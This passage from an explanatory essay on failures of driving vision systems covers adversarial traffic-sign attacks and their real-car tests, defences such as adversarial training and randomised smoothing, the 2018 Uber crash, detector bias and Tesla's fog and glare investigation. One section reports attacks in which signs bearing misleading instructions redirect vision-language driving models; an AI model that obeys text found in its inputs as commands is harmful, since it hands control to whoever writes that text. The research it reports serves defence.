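The experiment had important limits. The researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car's software first has to find the sign in the whole scene. With a partly random crop, the first classifier answered "speed limit 45" only about 70% of the time, though it was still wrong 90% of the time. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs did not fool ordinary object detectors, which search the whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved version that fooled one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts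 this dispute and notes that attacks that work on image files often fail on physical objects.

The first test on a production car followed in 2019. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues placed altered speed limit signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. These successes included signs that made the car display the wrong limit and signs that froze its sign reader for about a minute. The team had chosen the signs from about 1,500 candidates because they worked best against another classifier. The test therefore shows that a determined attacker could find signs that worked on this car, but the 40% does not measure how often altered signs work in general.

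### Thirty tests on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They don't say which car gave which result, but the four were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including one from Eykholt's group, and made two versions of each, using two public detectors in place of the cars' unknown software. One car reported only stop signs, two reported only speed limits and one reported both, which made five functions to attack. The team tried all six versions on each function, for 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

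The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on models other than the ones the attacks were designed for. Those earlier rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

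Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still read altered speed limit signs correctly. The average success rate of 6.67% is misleading for this stop-sign function, because an attacker could rent the same car model, try all six versions and use one that works. By that measure, one of the five functions was completely open to attack. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturer.

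The 28 failures are weaker evidence than they look. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, because at that rate it would fail all three times in about 5% of cases (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks from the published descriptions, and they ran the tests on a car-park roof on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

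### Cars that remember signs

One possible reason for the failures is what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that location. To test for this, the team showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the location. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds.

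This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has n moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack works at each of them with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must work every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To create a fake sign, it needs to work only once. The probabilities are

hiding a sign: pⁿ

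faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding a sign succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Faking one fails only if all ten attempts fail, which has probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a fake sign in about 65% of approaches, but it almost never hides a real one.

Both formulas treat the moments as independent, but an attack's successes cluster just as a classifier's ordinary misses do. At p = 0.9, if the result were the same at all ten moments, hiding and faking would each succeed 90% of the time. The real chance of hiding a sign is therefore probably between 35% and 90%.

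The success rate also changes with distance, which an average doesn't show. In tests with full access to the model, the attack from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in nearly all frames taken from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. Wang and colleagues use a version of the hiding formula that multiplies the rates at the different distances, which gives 6.6%. For another attack, tested on models it wasn't designed for, their formulas give 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

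A slower car also has more chances to detect the sign. Suppose a sign comes into range at 30 metres and the software needs a second to register it. A car at 30 mph then has about two chances and a car at 5 mph about 13. With p = 0.9, the sign stays hidden 81% of the time at 30 mph but only 25% of the time at 5 mph. Some of the stickers that failed on the car-park roof might therefore work in traffic.

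Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Every attack failed on the one car that didn't store signs, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. The manufacturers' software may differ too much from the public detectors for attacks to transfer well.

Later work with fake signs fits the formulas better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed patterns that people see as logos or graffiti but software detects as a traffic sign. They report a 97% success rate on two production cars from leading brands. A carmaker could make fake signs harder to pass off by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign, but that would also make real signs easier to hide.

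### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. It looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on the worst allowed version of each training image, rather than on the image itself. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives the usual formula, which in the notation used here is

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

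where y is the correct label. Training alternates between the two parts. The software first looks for a harmful change to each image in a batch, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It can't check every possible change, so the trained model may resist the attacks used in training and still fail under a better one.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, became the standard test for defences after its developers ran it on more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), those runs showed that published figures had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

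*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 models on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each set of pictures when an attacker may change every number in a picture by up to the stated limit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

| Pictures | Limit on each change | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
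|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, replacing the best ordinary model with the most robust one would raise the error rate on unaltered pictures from 9% to about 21%, and the robust model would still get 38% of pictures wrong under attack. The defence itself accounts for only part of that increase, since the two models also differ in design. Robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so current methods may do better than these figures suggest.

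An adversarially robust model doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing 21 robust ImageNet models.

### Guarantees from random noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect because the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original.

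Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform from the ImageNet retests. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

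When there are only two categories, a change of size r reduces the winning share at worst from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ reverses the probit transform. A change of 0.3 can reduce a 90% share to about 75%, which leaves the answer the same. A change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, which ties the vote.

The formula works for classifiers of any size, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The software also has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error and may take too long for a moving car. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a model that was 67% accurate without an attack, and could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5. For changes of up to 2.0, that figure fell to 19%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019)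 combined the two defences and raised the figure for changes of up to 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

These changes are tiny. A change of size 0.64, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, moves each pixel value by less than half a brightness step. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes the pixel values there by half their range has an ℓ2 norm of about 19, thirty times the guaranteed radius. It also exceeds the 4/255 limit used on RobustBench. So neither the guarantee nor the leaderboard figures show how well a model would recognize a stop sign with stickers on it.

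### Driving models that read

Some experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain driving decisions in words. These models can read any writing in view, including writing placed by an attacker. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed such models signs with misleading instructions. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on a driving model in simulation and in at least 87% on a small real vehicle under the best conditions.

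Some attempts to mislead models with signs failed. One driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed, but it followed another version of the sign with the same word. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text can also delay a robot's decision by making its model reason for too long.

This weakness comes with the ability to follow written instructions, which an ordinary sign classifier lacks. Limiting the size of pixel changes doesn't help, because the writing is large and visible. The model has to treat text in the scene as information about the surroundings, never as a command, while still following real signs.

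### Who would gain from an attack

Some people conclude that if altered signs can fool a model, it shouldn't control anything that can injure someone. They argue that attackers adapt, and that many cars run the same software, so a pattern that fools one may fool them all. Eykholt and colleagues also warn against relying on changes in light, distance and angle to defeat an attack, since their stickers worked despite all three.

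Others object that attackers have easier means. Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove it or cover it, which takes no technical knowledge and affects human drivers too. Zhao makes the related argument that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is attacking. For safety, Zhao would rather measure how often a model fails under random changes and keep that rate below an acceptable level. Worst-case tests would still be needed for security.

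Which view is right depends on who would gain from an attack in a given use. Hardly anyone gains from a crash at a junction, and a vandal who wants to cause one doesn't need adversarial stickers. The stickers would mainly be useful to someone who wanted to harm one company's cars without affecting other traffic or drawing attention. Ma and colleagues point out that placing stickers requires access to the sign and that routine inspections can find them. The threat of stickers is therefore a weak reason to reject a sign reader that supports an attentive driver. Missing or dirty signs are a more likely problem, and a car that can't handle them isn't ready to drive itself anyway.

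Fake signs are a more serious concern. An attacker can put a pattern that the model detects as a sign on a billboard or the back of a van without access to a real sign, and people may not recognise it as an attack. Someone could instead hang up a copy of a real stop sign, but other drivers would notice it. Most people would still gain little from such an attack, but a driverless taxi company should expect pranks and sabotage. The company can check detected signs against a map. For 12 of 13 car brands, however, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or websites that sign recognition used anything but the camera.

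The argument that attackers have easier means largely fails for models that follow written text, because holding up a sign is already easy. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a police drone following a getaway car. The people in the car have an obvious reason to show it a false instruction, and they can't simply remove the drone.

Worst-case testing is even more important when the person who supplies the image is paid according to the model's answer. Suppose an insurer let a classifier approve claims from customers' photographs of damaged cars. A dishonest customer could change any pixel, submit many versions and lose little when one failed. An insurer planning such a system should judge it by its accuracy under attack, which is 62% at best on RobustBench's ImageNet test, and have a person check claims before paying them.

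## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had altered anything to fool the car. It was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar. Software drove it while an employee, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and videos in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

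### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lights. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
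| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

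The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

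### How each new category erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal", meaning what objects of that category usually do. In the simplest case, an object at position y₁ at time t₁ and at y₂ at time t₂ will at a later time t be at

y(t) = y₂ + (t − t₂) × (y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

Estimating an object's motion takes at least two positions. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary again after almost every change. A person walking at a normal pace of 1.4 metres a second crosses one of that road's lanes in about three seconds.

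When the category stayed the same for a moment, the goal the software assigned to it caused a different error. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually travel along it, so the software predicted that Herzberg would too, although she was walking across. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" category and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Even classifying the victim correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing the street only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

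Uber had deliberately built in the braking delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. After the wait, it braked hard only if it could then avoid the collision within those limits, and not if braking would only make the impact less severe.

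Based on the logged speeds, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. It could still have done so until a little over two seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at once within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the deceleration had to build up slowly. The full force of the brakes, applied instantly, could just about have stopped the car. The wrong predictions therefore took up most of the time in which the car could have stopped, and the braking rules kept it from stopping in the time that remained.

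### Closed lists and unfamiliar things

A classifier with a closed list of categories has to assign every object to one of them. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, which probably explains some of the switching, though the NTSB doesn't identify its cause. For example, the scores might be 0.41 for bicycle and 0.38 for pedestrian in one frame, and the reverse in the next. The scores have hardly changed, but software that receives only the winning category now predicts a different movement. If it received all the scores, it could prepare for both movements.

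A system can also classify a person correctly but predict their movement poorly. *Self-driving cars risk blind spot for vulnerable road users* (Visavadia, 2026) reports on a study in which runners took more risks than walkers when crossing roads and were less likely to slow down or stop. A system that expects every pedestrian to move like a walker would misjudge runners.

Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "none of these". One common method uses the network's internal description of an image, a list of numbers h(x) that it computes just before the final scores. Developers calculate the average description μₖ of the training images in each category k. The classifier then reports an unknown object when

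the smallest of ‖h(x) − μₖ‖ over all categories k > τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold. A low threshold flags many ordinary objects as unknown, and a high one lets unfamiliar objects pass as familiar. No threshold helps when the network describes an unfamiliar object much like a familiar one. Developers can also test the method only on unfamiliar objects that they have thought of.

Uber's software already had a category for unknown objects, but using it made matters worse because the software assumed that unknown objects didn't move. Recognising that an object is unknown helps only if the rest of the system responds sensibly, such as by slowing down.

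The alternative is to detect any obstacle, even one the system can't classify. A common form is the occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates the chance that each one contains something solid. If a sensor reading on its own implies a probability p that a cell is occupied, the software multiplies the cell's odds by p/(1 − p). Starting from even odds, three readings with p = 0.7 give odds of (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. Comparing grids over time shows which objects are moving and how fast, without classifying them.

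This approach also has limits. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but a cloud of exhaust steam can produce the same false reading many times in a row. A plastic bag can look as solid as a rock, so the car may brake unnecessarily, which Uber wanted to avoid. Distant or thin objects return few laser points, which makes them harder to detect. The grid also doesn't distinguish a child at the kerb, who may step out, from a post. Cars therefore need to classify objects to anticipate their movement, but they should be able to avoid hitting an object they haven't classified.

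After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its category changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Uber made the changes with this crash in mind.

### Which road users detectors miss

Researchers have since measured how detection differs between groups of road users, mostly by running research detectors on single photographs. A car with lidar and tracking gets more chances to detect a person, so the miss rates below are not those of any car on sale, and the differences between groups are more informative.

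Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street scenes with 20,115 pedestrians whom they had labelled as adults or children. On average the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. At night they missed 63.2% and 37.7%, though the main night-time dataset contained only 68 children. Even Cascade R-CNN, one of the better detectors, missed 26.6% of children but just 5.1% of adults. Its overall miss rate of about 5.8% hides this gap because only 591 of the pedestrians were children.

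Children's small size in the image may matter more than their rarity in the data, since Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians in general tended to be small. They found no significant average difference by skin tone or gender, although the detectors missed women more often than men at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tested a different detector, did find effects of skin tone and body size, depending on the mix of people in the scene.

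A person's position also affects whether they are detected. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Drivers see people crossing the road from the side, and the detectors missed people seen from that angle 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Side views made up 31% of the images, slightly more than back views, so rarity is unlikely to explain the difference here either. When an obstacle such as a parked car hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by about 21 points.

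The choice of threshold made an even larger difference. One general-purpose detector missed 5.9% of pedestrians when it reported every box, and 62.0% when it reported only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8% with the same change. A developer who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms needs to know how many more pedestrians the detector will miss.

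Standard tests can't show whether detection is worse for wheelchair users, because the main driving datasets don't distinguish people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026, *PMMA*). An older dataset does, but it covers only indoor scenes, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*. DREDF (2025), a US disability rights group, says that the data used to train self-driving cars often leave out wheelchair users, but it gives no measurement.

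Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with mobility aids in a car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. The best reached a mean average precision of 49.5%. This score combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, averaged over categories and over stricter and looser rules for how well a box must fit. Detectors also lose points for confusing the nine categories, some of which are very similar, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person pushing an occupied one, so the score doesn't mean that the best detector missed half of the wheelchair users. The volunteers were graduate students who don't use these aids, so the results may not carry over to people who do.

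New kinds of vehicle create similar gaps. *MicroVision* (2026) provides more than 8,000 images of e-scooters and other small vehicles on pavements and cycle paths, which earlier datasets rarely covered. Its labels distinguish vehicles with riders from parked ones, which matters a great deal for predicting movement.

### The long tail

Engineers call the many situations that each occur very rarely the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. The chance that a fleet has not yet met a given kind after n miles is about

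e^(−n / 100,000,000).

After a million miles, 99% of these kinds are still missing from the fleet's data, and after 100 million miles, 37% still are. By contrast, a situation that occurs every 1,000 miles appears about 1,000 times in the first million. Collecting more data therefore captures the most common missing situations first, and each further improvement takes more driving. Training adds to the problem because it minimises the average loss, and a one-in-a-million image contributes almost nothing to that average.

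Developers can use Good–Turing estimation to predict roughly what share of future events will be of a kind they haven't recorded. That share is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events recorded. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual events and 200 of them are the only one of their kind, about 2% of the next unusual events will be of a new kind. This works only if conditions stay the same, so a move to another city makes the estimate unreliable.

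Companies can prepare a model for rare events by searching their recordings for similar scenes, staging the events with volunteers or simulating them, and giving the rare images more weight in training. But someone has to think of the situation first, and some problems persist even after a fix, as Waymo found with stopped school buses.

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its drivers knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, so this was not a rare, long-tail event. The system's design did not account for it, and more data alone would not have fixed that.

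### Whether the cause was perception or management

The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list the classifier's errors as a cause or contributing factor. One could conclude that the crash was a failure of management and is weak evidence about vision models.

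Uber had no dedicated safety division, and supervisors rarely watched the videos of their drivers. Months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state agencies had collected no safety information from the companies testing in Arizona.

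Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with that system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

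However, disabling that system was also a decision about perception, because it removed a second, independent means of detecting people. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the software's known trouble with classifying pedestrians and predicting their paths. The crash would not have happened without both the classifier's errors and management's failure to provide a good fallback for them.

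Naming the driver as the main cause is harder to defend. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips on the same route, and objects that the Board still treated Uber as only a contributor. The driver did break a clear rule by watching a show. But the Board's own review of the research supports much of Green's point. The Board found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails.

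A better classifier can make the whole system less safe if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a model makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the driver catches 99% of them, so 10 get through. An improved model makes only 100, but the driver, who now sees errors less often, catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. A company that relies on a safety driver therefore has to measure the driver's attention as carefully as the model's accuracy. Uber already had cameras in the car for this. After the crash, it added an automatic alert for drivers who looked away and put a second person back in the car.

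## Tesla's camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust

Uber's test car had radars and a lidar as well as cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and its cars now drive by cameras alone. When it made the change, Tesla added software meant to warn the driver when the camera images are too poor to drive by. The warning matters most for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Several cars have crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the warning software works.

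### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 in response to four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that each happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The case now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents to examine. In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, and it now asks more specifically whether the software detects the problem and warns the driver appropriately.

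In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

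Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher. Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare. The public evidence shows a specific way in which the system fails, but not whether FSD crashes in fog more often than people do.

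In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to issue an alert after it first detects an obscured area. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Most answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, with the investigation still open, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer a question about reducing false alarms.

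### Why an unseen car looks like an empty road

When fog hides a car or pushes the car's score below the threshold, an object detector outputs no box, and the rest of the software receives the same empty list as when the road is empty. This may have happened in some further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, since in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

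How much an empty list means depends on the miss rate. Let q be the chance that there is a car ahead, before looking, and m the chance that the detector misses it. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a car is there although the detector reports none is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

If the prior probability that an object is ahead is q = 0.3 and the detector misses 1% of objects in clear weather, the probability that an object is there when the detector reports none is about 0.4%. If fog raises the miss rate to 60%, that probability rises to about 20%. Software that doesn't account for the higher miss rate will drive on as if the road were clear. The detector's confidence scores don't help, because it assigns them only to objects it detects.

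The car therefore needs a runtime monitor that judges whether the cameras still show enough. A simple one measures the image itself, for example its contrast or the share of pixels at maximum brightness. In uniform fog, the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls with distance d roughly as

contrast = original contrast × e^(−3d/V),

where V is the visibility, the distance at which only about 5% of the contrast remains. If V is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast. A monitor that estimates V can predict how far ahead the detector will work, as long as developers have measured the detector at different levels of contrast.

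Sudden loss of visibility is harder to handle than fog that thickens slowly. A car that comes over a hill into low sun, or drives into a cloud of dust, can lose most of its view within a second or two, and earlier images may show little sign of the glare or dust ahead.

### How fog spoils confidence scores

Developers could instead have the monitor use the detector's scores, so that it warns when confidence drops. This works only if the scores stay calibrated, meaning that they match the share of answers that are right. To check this, developers sort test answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

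ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average score|.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 answers in clear weather and 1,000 in fog.

| Average score in band | Answers, clear | Right, clear | Answers, fog | Right, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 95% | 300 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 74% | 400 | 55% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 56% | 300 | 35% |

In clear weather the calibration error is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.004, which is excellent. In fog it is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.185. The average confidence score falls from 0.85 to 0.75 in fog, but accuracy falls further, from about 85% to 57%. A developer who trusts answers in the top confidence band expects one error in 20 but gets one in five in fog.

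The usual correction for badly calibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw numbers by a fixed number T before the softmax. Raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 give a top score of 0.84, which drops to 0.63 with T = 2. The ranking of the answers doesn't change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks of the time were often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely fixed this on images like the training images.

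But developers choose T using a particular set of images, and a value that suits clear weather may not suit fog. Training also doesn't ensure that a network produces sensible raw numbers for images unlike those it was trained on, and an unfamiliar input can inflate them. With two categories, raw numbers of 4 and 2 give a top score of 0.88, and doubling both gives 0.98, even though the network has no more information about the object.

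Ensembles hold up somewhat better. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. The networks tend to give similar scores on familiar images, because training pushed them all towards the same answers, but their scores can vary more on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, as it would be if all five scores were 0.6, but the spread suggests that the image is unlike those the networks were trained on.

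*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared such methods on increasingly corrupted images. Ensembles did best overall, and about five networks were enough for most of the gain, but every method became less reliable as the corruption grew stronger. Five networks also need about five times the computation, which is a problem in a car, and if none of them was trained on dusty images, they may all miss the same truck.

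### Whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to detect

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag any image unlike the training data. One method, also used in open-set recognition, flags images whose internal representation in the model is far from those of the known categories. The simplest method flags images for which the model's highest category score is low. On OpenOOD, a public benchmark, the simplest method has an AUC of about 0.85 for images very different from ImageNet's and about 0.76 for closely related ones. By 2024, newer methods reached about 0.96 on the very different images but only about 0.81 on the closely related ones. Better classifiers may not help much further, since *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that detection declined slightly among the most accurate ones.

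*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the problem is built in, because networks learn only the features that separate their known categories. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify a picture of an aeroplane if the picture has strongly "cat" features. Low confidence doesn't prove that an image is unfamiliar either, since a blurry cat is hard to classify but still familiar. The paper finds that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch between confidence and familiarity.

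Guérin and colleagues (2023) make a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A safety monitor should detect when the model is wrong, but a model can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Tesla's cars have presumably recorded a great deal of fog, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images might not flag it, even when it causes the model to make mistakes. The detector might also flag a van painted in an odd pattern, even though the car would brake for the van anyway.

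For driving, the second objection seems more important. A useful monitor would estimate the distance at which the system can still detect a vehicle or pedestrian, and compare it with the car's stopping distance. Developers can train one on recorded drives by marking the moments when the detector missed something. They can find these misses using lidar on a test car or the camera's own later images, since a truck that becomes visible at 20 metres was also there at 60. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train its warning software, and how many degraded images the software missed.

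### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar on safety grounds. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages to a journalist in which he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. The argument has some basis, because ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but height poorly, so a bridge can look like a stopped truck. When the radar and camera readings conflict, the software has to choose between them.

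A small calculation shows when a second sensor makes things worse. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by 2 metres and a radar's by 4. The best average gives the camera a weight of 0.8 and the radar 0.2, and has a typical error of

√(0.8² × 2² + 0.2² × 4²) ≈ 1.8 metres.

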